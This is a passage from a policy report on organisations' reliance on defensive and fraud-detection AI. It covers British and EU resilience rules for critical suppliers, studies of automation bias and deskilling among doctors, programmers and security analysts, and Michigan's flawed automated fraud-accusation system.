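Chismon says that agentic defence is not ready for organisations to rely on and that they should keep improving their security in the traditional way. Guidance that the US NSA published with the NCSC and other agencies similarly recommends introducing AI agents in stages, with human oversight. RUSI thinks that Britain will still need a well-educated cyber workforce. None of these sources recommends rushing to replace people, which is the concern behind the fragility argument, although a company under pressure to cut costs might follow only the advice to adopt AI.

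Bernardi and colleagues also recommend fallbacks. For attacks on critical infrastructure, they suggest separate and redundant systems, such as backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the power grid or repairing compromised computers. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to assume that breaches will happen, train their teams and test their response plans. These measures would limit damage from any cause, so they offer some protection against a faulty defensive AI as well as an attacker.

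However, these measures were designed for successful attacks. Losing the AI itself is a different problem, which defenders faced in June 2026 when they lost access to some frontier models. A generator can keep a hospital running after an attack, but it can't help the security team decide which of 3,000 alerts to investigate.

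## The case for accepting dependence and managing it

Financial regulators accept that banks will rely on outside technology and that it will sometimes fail, so they try to make failures rare, small and short. Society already treats electricity and cloud computing this way, and few people would give up the power grid because of blackouts.

The earlier example of twenty banks that share one AI shows why recovery matters. Halving the chance of a failure would cut their average yearly loss from 60 to 50, but they would still lose 2,040 in their worst year. Halving the cost of a failure, perhaps by recovering faster, would cut the average equally and reduce the worst year's loss to 1,040. Faster recovery also helps when nobody knows how likely a failure is, as is usual with a new technology.

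### What a firm has to do

*The AI Resilience Gap*, by Jonathan Shelby of Oxford University, explains how Britain's operational resilience rules work. The rules come from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. A bank could apply them to its customers' transfers, for example.

The bank starts by identifying its important business services, which are services that customers receive, such as sending money. The fraud model is one of the things that sending money depends on. For each service, the bank then sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it will allow. It might decide that customers can go without transfers for at most four hours.

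Next, the bank maps the staff, systems and suppliers behind the service. Shelby warns that firms often miss AI at this stage because it is built into a product they bought for another reason. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has argued that AI may also help with the mapping by spotting dependencies that people would overlook.

The bank must then show that it could stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, such as losing the supplier of its fraud model on a payday. If it stops all transfers until it can check them again, it has four hours to restore the model or find another way to do the checks. So it also needs a plan for leaving the supplier, such as switching to a different model or going back to fixed rules and staff review.

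British firms have had to meet these rules in full since 2025. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, imposes similar duties, including incident reporting and resilience tests. AI that supports a financial service falls under DORA like any other technology. The FCA applies its existing resilience rules to AI and does not plan to write AI-specific ones.

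### Which suppliers the regulators oversee

A bank can choose Amazon as a supplier but has little say in how it runs its data centres, so Britain and the EU have given regulators powers over the most important suppliers. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, a regulator usually recommends the company, which then has three months to make its case, and the Treasury decides within another three. Once a company is designated, regulators can demand information from it, assess its resilience and enforce rules written for such suppliers.

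The Treasury was slow to use this power. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later no supplier had been through the process. Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In April its chair, Meg Hillier, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

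The Treasury's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer.

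The EU has not designated one either. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 19 critical providers that European authorities named in November 2025. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

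Some AI may already fall under British oversight, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as cloud computing. However, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight covers only the systemic services that a company provides to the financial sector. The announcement lists the companies but not those services, so it leaves unclear whether their AI models are covered.

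Firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for supplier failures even when a supplier is designated a critical third party, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). A bank also can't treat designation as a certificate of quality, security or reliability. Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) records that the minister in charge, Rachel Blake, wrote to Parliament that designation implies no judgement on any of these.

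### Why AI strains the rules

Shelby argues that AI rules and resilience rules have developed separately. AI rules, such as the EU's AI Act, mostly concern whether a system is safe, fair and accurate, while resilience rules concern whether a service survives the loss of a system. A fraud-detection model could satisfy every AI rule and still leave its bank unable to cope if the supplier withdrew it.

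An AI system can also fail while it is still running. Suppose a fraud model blocks 120 of the 150 frauds in a million payments, then only 60 after scammers change their methods or the supplier updates the model. Missed frauds have tripled, from 30 to 90, but the model still responds to every request on time, so a tolerance set in hours of downtime would not be breached.

Shelby recommends that firms set a tolerance for wrong answers too. A bank could test the model on 100 known frauds every day and switch to its fallback if the model caught fewer than 70. The test should reveal a bad update quickly, but it would be much less useful against a new scam, which the bank may discover only when customers complain.

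He acknowledges that such monitoring is harder when a firm uses a model through an outside company's interface, because the company can change the model without notice. Many firms are in this position. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, only 24% of respondents said they understood third-party AI systems deeply, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances.

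To decide which systems need the most attention, Shelby sorts them by their importance and by what would happen without them.

| Tier | Importance to the service | If the firm loses the AI | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | The firm has no workable alternative | Obtain assurance from the supplier, plan an exit, tell the board and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Another model, fixed rules or staff can take over | Rehearse the switch regularly |
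| 3 | Low | The firm has no workable alternative | Limit its use and make sure it does not become important |
| 4 | Low | Another model can take over | Monitor it normally |

This makes the task more manageable, since firms in the survey rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material.

One of Shelby's examples is a bank that replaces the fixed rules in its transaction monitoring with machine learning. The model belongs in tier 2 if the bank keeps the old rules in working order, and in tier 1 if it scraps them and has no other way to monitor transactions. A manual fallback likewise counts only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the work and who practise it. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists in the firm's documents but not in its operations. According to the fragility argument, fallbacks decay in this way. A supervisor could check for this decay by asking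 the bank to run the fallback for a day.

Firms cannot check for shared dependence in the same way, because a bank knows its own suppliers but not those of its rivals. Each of twenty banks could correctly report that it relies on one outside model without knowing that all twenty rely on the same one. Regulators can collect this information from every firm. Shelby's framework mainly takes the point of view of a single firm, and he describes combining firms' assessments into a measure for the sector as an open problem.

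### What regulators say about sharing the same AI

The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) sets out its Financial Policy Committee's view of three ways in which AI could affect cyber attacks on finance. In the best case, defenders use the most advanced models well enough to stay ahead of attackers. The committee expects some dependence on defensive AI even then, and thinks that if firms rely on a handful of AI companies to find and fix their weaknesses, this could create a new kind of concentration risk.

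In the middle scenario, large firms defend themselves better, but many of them are still affected at once if a shared supplier is attacked or shuts down a service as a precaution. In the worst case, attackers find flaws faster than firms can repair them, and the backlog of known flaws grows sharply.

All three scenarios involve far more software fixes, and rushed fixes can cause outages. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox bugs in one month, around 20 times its normal rate, according to the report. A security team that relied on AI for this much work could hardly return to its old pace if the AI disappeared, because attackers would still be looking for the remaining flaws.

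The committee nonetheless endorses guidance from May 2026 that firms should consider AI-enabled defences to keep up with AI-driven attacks, even though these defences create the risk. It also asks firms to prepare for the defences to fail. It is considering whether to expect more of firms for their most important systems, such as a way to rebuild them from scratch in an isolated environment, or a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. A stand-in facility would help after the loss of a fraud model only if it could check payments without that model.

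The Bank of England's concern has grown during the year. In April Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told the Treasury Committee in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in a way that endangered the financial system, though the risks could rise rapidly. She also rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. By November, the Financial Policy Committee thought that advances in AI were already deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Firms also expect the problem to get worse. In the survey, 40% of respondents rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

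According to Shelby, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, has reached similar conclusions about concentration. In June 2026 it began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI, some of which relate to cyber risk. These are still proposals, so banks cannot yet use them to judge how much reliance on one supplier is too much.

The Bank's July warning about a handful of AI providers concerns cyber defence, not fraud. On fraud, the Bank says in the report that payments made by AI agents will raise new questions about detection and liability. The warning would also apply to fraud detection if many banks bought it from a few suppliers.

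### Can a bank change models in time?

The comparison with electricity fails when a bank has to replace a fraud model. A generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, but a second model will give the same payment a different score, and the bank chose its thresholds to suit the first. If the replacement gives honest payments slightly higher scores, the old threshold could block 5,000 honest payments in a million instead of 1,000, the same effect as moving from the middle threshold to the low one in the earlier example.

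Staff would have to test the new model on recent payments and adjust the thresholds before they could trust it. They are unlikely to manage that within four hours unless they have already been running the new model alongside the first. Running both would mean the bank pays for two models every year, including years when nothing goes wrong.

Replacing a model is easier for some tasks than for others. In the British government's pilot, many leading models scanned code about equally well. Shelby suggests building a software layer between a firm's applications and the model, so that staff can redirect requests to another supplier without rewriting everything. Wraight reports that Form3, one of the newly designated suppliers, already runs its payment services on several companies' clouds at once. This is a good precedent for infrastructure but a weaker one for AI, because a program should give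 the same results on any cloud, while a different model may give different results.

A second product may not even be an alternative. Business Quarter points out that firms have to consider the model developer behind a software supplier as well as the supplier itself. If two fraud products rely on the same underlying model, switching between them achieves nothing when that model fails. (Whether two different models would miss the same attacks is a separate question.)

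Even a sound exit plan may fail if everyone uses it on the same day. Suppose three suppliers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. If the largest fails and its customers move to the other two in proportion to their market shares, both must double their capacity at once. The Bank acknowledges a related problem in its worst-case scenario, in which suppliers may be unable to support all their affected clients at the same time.

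The regulators' first reply is that a bank doesn't have to replace the model within its tolerance, because the tolerance applies to the service. The bank could cap transfers at £500, apply fixed rules and hold larger payments for staff to check. This is a fair answer if the reduced service is safe and the bank has enough staff to provide it.

They would address the problem of simultaneous exits by testing many firms together. The Bank is working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests, and expects to give more weight to disruption that hits several firms at once. Breeden notes that an industry group has published two severe scenarios for firms to practise. Both are about attackers who use AI. A test of the fragility argument would also have to remove the defenders' AI and measure how many firms stayed within tolerance.

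### Suppliers and services outside the rules

The government defends the short list of critical suppliers as proportionate and expects it to stay short, although the law sets no limit. The Bank also expects resilience from important suppliers that the Treasury has not designated, but its direct powers over them are weaker, so it relies mainly on the banks that buy from them. Direct regulation remains an open question. In July 2026 Sheldon Mills of the FCA said that Britain should review whether general-purpose models such as ChatGPT need regulating (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*).

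These resilience rules apply to financial firms, so they don't require TikTok to plan for the loss of its classifiers. Extending them to social media platforms would require a different measure of disruption. If TikTok's classifiers stopped working, people could still post and watch videos, so the service would count as available by the usual measure while harmful posts spread. Someone would have to decide how much harmful material is tolerable and for how long, which is harder to agree on than a maximum outage for bank transfers.

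Public agencies also fall outside the financial rules. No FCA supervisor asks a tax office that uses AI to detect fraud whether its staff could take over. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the rules for essential and digital services, and the Bank expects it to help in sectors such as energy and telecoms if the government implements it well. But stronger cyber security would not in itself give the tax office a fallback for its fraud model.

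## Does reliance on AI erode defenders' skills?

Engineers worried that automation would erode operators' skills long before banks used AI to detect fraud. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. An operator who has only watched the machine for months is out of practice, yet taking over requires more skill than usual because something has usually gone wrong by then. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

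Operators learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, and she thought classroom teaching a poor substitute. Supervisors of the automated plants of her day had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, so those who controlled one manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Similarly, even a skilled security analyst who suddenly had to sort every alert by hand would lack a sense of what was normal on the network that day.

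Relying on AI has three effects that are easy to confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it did not flag, and it does harm while the AI is running. Deskilling in the narrow sense is the decay of an ability that someone once had. Newcomers may also never acquire the ability, because AI does the simple work they would have learned from. Each effect needs its own remedy. A better screen layout might reduce automation bias. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that decay is straightforward to remedy in principle, because the learner can return to the practice that AI displaced. People who never learned the work need training from scratch, which is possible only if someone is left who can train them.

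### Accepting the AI's mistakes

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias persists with new AI tools, and its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The report cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online workers each checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in them, but the screen attributed them to an AI. Half the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to type in the right ones.

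Workers who had to type the correction let more errors through (false negatives) but rejected fewer correct figures (false positives), so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). In security, accepting more false negatives to reduce false positives could be a bad trade, because a missed intrusion usually does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

Workers who liked AI overlooked more of its errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. They caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Everyone saw the supposed AI's figures, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them. The workers also earned £1.95 for a task outside their expertise, so their situation was very different from that of a bank's fraud analyst.

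Experts may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's crowdworking site, who had no stake in the answer. When experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent.

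*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the cases examined, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they seemed no more willing than the public to accept good advice. The experiment covered only errors made by following bad advice. Threats that the AI never mentions are probably a greater danger to defenders, because attackers try to look harmless to it.

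### Do experts get worse?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths and used it only on some days. In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

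The doctors may have lost skill or concentration, but the fall in detection has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest falls, as would happen if their early results had been partly luck. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, which is hard to explain if they had become worse at looking.

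In the study's favour, the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the result a contested first signal and notes that an earlier randomised trial of the same class of AI found no benefit from using it.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

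| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group's unaided detection differed significantly from its starting level. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Two of the seven also performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in that phase.

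Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the studies. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If people recover their skills once they return to unaided work, a long loss of defensive AI would do less harm than one would expect from the first days. But attackers have their best chance in the first days of an outage, and a team that needs a month to recover its skills may be attacked before then.

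Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small, and it did not test the same pilots before they got used to automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. The pattern is still worrying for defenders, whose work is almost entirely mental.

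### Do newcomers learn less?

The experimental evidence on learning is better, because researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI and test them afterwards. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

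The gap was largest on debugging, or working out why code is wrong, which is close to what a defender has to do when a fraud model or an automated patch goes wrong. Scores also seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on the AI to write or fix the code, and averages ranged from 24% to 39%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway.

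The loss can last for at least two days. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 students in which those who had worked without AI scored higher on a retention test, both immediately and 48 hours later. After 48 hours, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. One reason may be that the students without AI spent longer on the work, averaging 11.4 minutes on one task compared with 5.9 minutes for the AI group.

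In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of using AI. In the first experiment, people solved fractions with or without an AI, which was then removed without warning. The AI group solved 57% of the remaining problems and the control group 74%. That comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the AI's help had kept some weak participants in the sample. When they repeated the experiment with a test before anyone used AI, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, among 585 people.

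In the second experiment, most of the harm to performance was among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so part of the gap may come from people making less effort once they no longer had the AI. A security analyst would presumably try harder during an attack.

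Managers may struggle to notice when their staff lose skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI help only in the second. Those who had requested it solved 3.42 items a minute in the last phase, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help, so the 11% gap is not a reliable measure of harm. But people's results with the AI were consistently better than their later results without it. A bank that knows only how well its fraud team performs with its software therefore doesn't know how well the team would perform without it.

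These experiments lasted minutes or days, and none of the participants was learning a profession. The results support the claim that people learn less from a task when AI does the thinking, but they do not show that a junior analyst who works with an AI assistant for three years ends up less skilled than one who works without it.

### Evidence about defenders

Published claims about security analysts' unaided skills are mostly opinion and forecast. The research firm Gartner predicts that basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of security operations teams by 2030, according to Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*, but the article gives no data to support the figure. Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028* reports another forecast, that a third of senior security roles will be vacant by 2028, which Gartner's analysts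 link to the loss of junior posts. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* argues that a deskilled operator may be unable to step in when the AI misreads a situation or an adversary manipulates it. That is plausible, but the paper's evidence comes from studies of other professions.

Survey evidence suggests that AI may be reducing entry-level security work. BriefGlance's *Cybersecurity's Real Crisis* describes a SANS survey in which security analysts, a common first job in security, topped the list of roles affected by AI-related reductions, at 32%. This is probably the share of respondents who named the role, not the share of jobs lost, and only 16% reported outright cuts in headcount.

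*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of AI in a working security team. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at a large university for 14 months and built an AI companion that investigates an alert and drafts a report. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 alerts. They reused some or all of the AI's text in 91% of cases, and 35 of the reports contained its text word for word. They were more independent in their judgement, agreeing with the AI's verdict in 67% of cases and deleting its recommended action in about a third.

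The analysts often had context that the AI lacked. Of the 40 alerts that the AI labeled uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless, and 15 of those involved the same type of connection, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. Analysts pick up this context by working through alerts, much as Bainbridge's operators learned about their plants by running them.

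Banstola and colleagues did not test how well the analysts worked without the AI companion, so the study can't show whether the analysts lost any skill. It also can't rule out automation bias. The analysts never added an action that the AI had not proposed, perhaps because it had proposed everything necessary or because the analysts missed the same things it did.

The managers gave the companion only to analysts they considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months, because newer ones might not notice its mistakes. Most of the team were students who stayed for one or two years and learned on the job. If a future manager gave every recruit the AI on the first day, the team would soon have nobody who met the managers' condition for using it safely.

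The argument that AI erodes fraud investigators' skills rests mainly on analogy with doctors and programmers. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) covers a task closer to content moderation. Participants received correct AI help with one illegal post and faulty help with another, such as a citation of a similar but wrong section of the law. But they acted as ordinary users reporting posts, and a professional who sees hundreds of posts a day might respond differently.

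### Reasons to expect less harm

Much of the work that AI takes over teaches people little. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spent much of their shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small fraction of it making decisions. The AI companion saved its heaviest users an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per alert, though this estimate relies on analysts' recollection of how long manual work took. Repetitive work also wears people out and drives them to leave. An AI that kept experienced analysts in their jobs for another two years could preserve more expertise than it eroded.

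AI may also teach skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained conventionally, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. A three-year Japanese study of colonoscopy found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, and the doctors who were best at detection improved faster. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which might hide a loss of skill.

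Some skills are also no longer worth maintaining. Accountants don't need to add long columns by hand anymore, and few people want them to practise. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because they expect exact syntax to matter less than the ability to read code and find its faults. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* weighs the evidence for deskilling against a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

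The comparison with accountants works only if the tool stays available. Spreadsheets are almost always available, and nobody is trying to make them give wrong results. Attackers look for blind spots in defensive AI, and suppliers can withdraw it, so a bank may one day need skills that its analysts could safely forget in a normal year. Without AI, the analysts would have to recognise intrusions themselves, but they would not need every skill they have now. For example, a simple script could still copy values between browser tabs.

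### What protects skills

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She warned that a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular unaided work would protect defenders' skills. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If they did lose skill, they lost it despite far more unaided practice than a security team is likely to schedule. But if their results fell for some other reason, the study is not evidence against practice.

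Asking AI for hints instead of answers has more support. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse once they lost access to it, while a version designed as a tutor partly prevented the harm. A security tool could similarly point trainees to the relevant logs and leave the verdict to them, though the employer would lose some of the speed it bought the tool for.

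Another safeguard is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice, which preserves some practice and makes disagreement visible. It doesn't remove automation bias, since some participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* switched to a wrong answer even after committing to their own. The experiment doesn't show how much worse they would have done if they had seen the advice first. A team with thousands of alerts a day can do this only for a sample of them.

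Designers can also have the AI withhold predictions when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this by showing some clinicians all of an AI's predictions and others only those it had not withheld. Withholding reduced the harm from bad advice overall but led the clinicians to miss more cases. This makes it risky for intrusion detection, where people could take a missing prediction to mean that there is no threat.

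Making the AI's work easier to check looks more promising. Banstola and colleagues had their companion attach screenshots of the original sources to its reports, so that analysts could confirm a claim without repeating the search. Analysts had used the companion on only three alerts in the four weeks before this change, and they became much more willing to use it afterwards. Making checking easier also fits the finding by Beck and colleagues that people let more errors through when correcting them takes effort. But the screenshots were a way to increase use, and nobody tested whether they helped analysts catch more errors. Bainbridge observed that operators can write down numbers in a log without noticing what they are, and an analyst can presumably attach a screenshot in the same way.

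### A study that would settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same people work with and without AI in a random order. This design suits experienced staff but not newcomers, who can't unlearn what they picked up in the first half. A trial for security teams could instead assign analysts at random to one of three groups for a year. One group would sort all its alerts with AI, another would work without AI for one shift a week, and the third would never use it. Researchers would run the trial separately for experienced analysts and newcomers.

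All the analysts would take the same test before the trial, on the day the researchers switched off the AI, and a month later. They would sort recorded alerts that included real intrusions, some of which the AI had missed. The test on the day of the switch-off would show how a team copes with a sudden outage, and the last test would show whether it recovers. Researchers would need to separate scores for work with the AI from scores for work without it, a distinction that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats as central to measuring skill. They could measure automation bias by counting the cases that an analyst got right alone but wrong after seeing the AI's mistaken answer, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) does for pathologists.

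The trial would have to be fairly large. If analysts who never use AI catch 70% of the intrusions in the test, researchers would need about 350 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. One analyst's judgements tend to resemble each other, which might double that number. If each analyst were tested on 20 intrusions, the trial would need about 35 analysts per group, or just over 100 in total, plus the same number of recruits. The university team had 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, so a dozen or more centres of that size would have to take part.

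Even a year-long study may be too short to show how relying on AI affects recruits who would otherwise have become senior analysts after five years. Employers could start collecting longer-term evidence now by testing each year's recruits without AI and keeping the results.

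## What happened when fraud and moderation decisions lost their human reviewers

Skilled reviewers can catch a system's mistakes only if their employer still lets them see its decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide who had committed fraud, and in 2020 YouTube and Facebook let classifiers remove posts that a person would normally have checked first. Meta and TikTok are now replacing moderators permanently.

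### Michigan's fraud accusations

In 2012 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency laid off 400 employees, a third of its workforce, according to Bridge Michigan. A year later it installed the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, one contractor recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find claimants guilty of fraud, which they thought too harsh.

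MiDAS began operating on 1 October 2013. It compared the benefits people received with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave only a total, the software divided it equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a week for five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks, as the law allowed. MiDAS would record about $385 in wages for every week, including the eight in which she earned nothing, and flag her for possible fraud.

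MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she thought she was entitled to benefits. If she ticked "I needed the money", MiDAS classified her case as intentional fraud, even if she had denied lying. It did the same if she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. The agency's emails told people to check their accounts but did not mention fraud. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped receiving benefits and had little reason to log in.

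Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded that people it accused of fraud repay their benefits, with a penalty of up to four times the amount and interest of 1% a month. People had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Even a prompt appeal did not always prevent this. Grant Bauserman protested in time after the agency billed him $19,910 in December 2014, but it took his tax refund the following June. It cancelled the accusation and returned the money in September 2015, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

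The judges who heard appeals noticed the problem early. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, cites an April 2014 decision that attributed a false accusation to a glitch in MiDAS. Some records had apparently been lost in the move from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe, and MiDAS couldn't read faxed documents. The agency still kept issuing automatic fraud decisions until August 2015.

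### How many accusations were wrong

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in 22 months, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed 22,427 cases, and the Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate among those the software had decided automatically. The agency admitted that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people, which is consistent with these figures.

The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This error rate was about half the rate for cases decided without staff, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. It was still far too high for accusations of fraud. Staff who decided cases used the same decision rules as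 the software, so they could easily repeat its mistakes. One plaintiff in the district court case had moved to a homeless shelter and given the agency her new address. Employees' names appear beside almost every step in her file, but the agency found her guilty without resending the questionnaire that had gone to her old address.

The agency later estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been fully automatic, a much smaller share than the first review implies, and the plaintiffs in *Cahoo* dropped their claim that there had been almost no human review. In the second review, examiners reversed every finding that rested on a person's failure to reply. A reversal therefore means only that the agency had not established fraud, and some of the people cleared may have broken the rules.

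Compensation took much longer than the reversals. In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to review its findings and to make the end of automatic decisions binding (agency announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that victims could sue the state for damages (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022). The state then settled for $20 million, which went beyond refunds to cover the later consequences of the accusations, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

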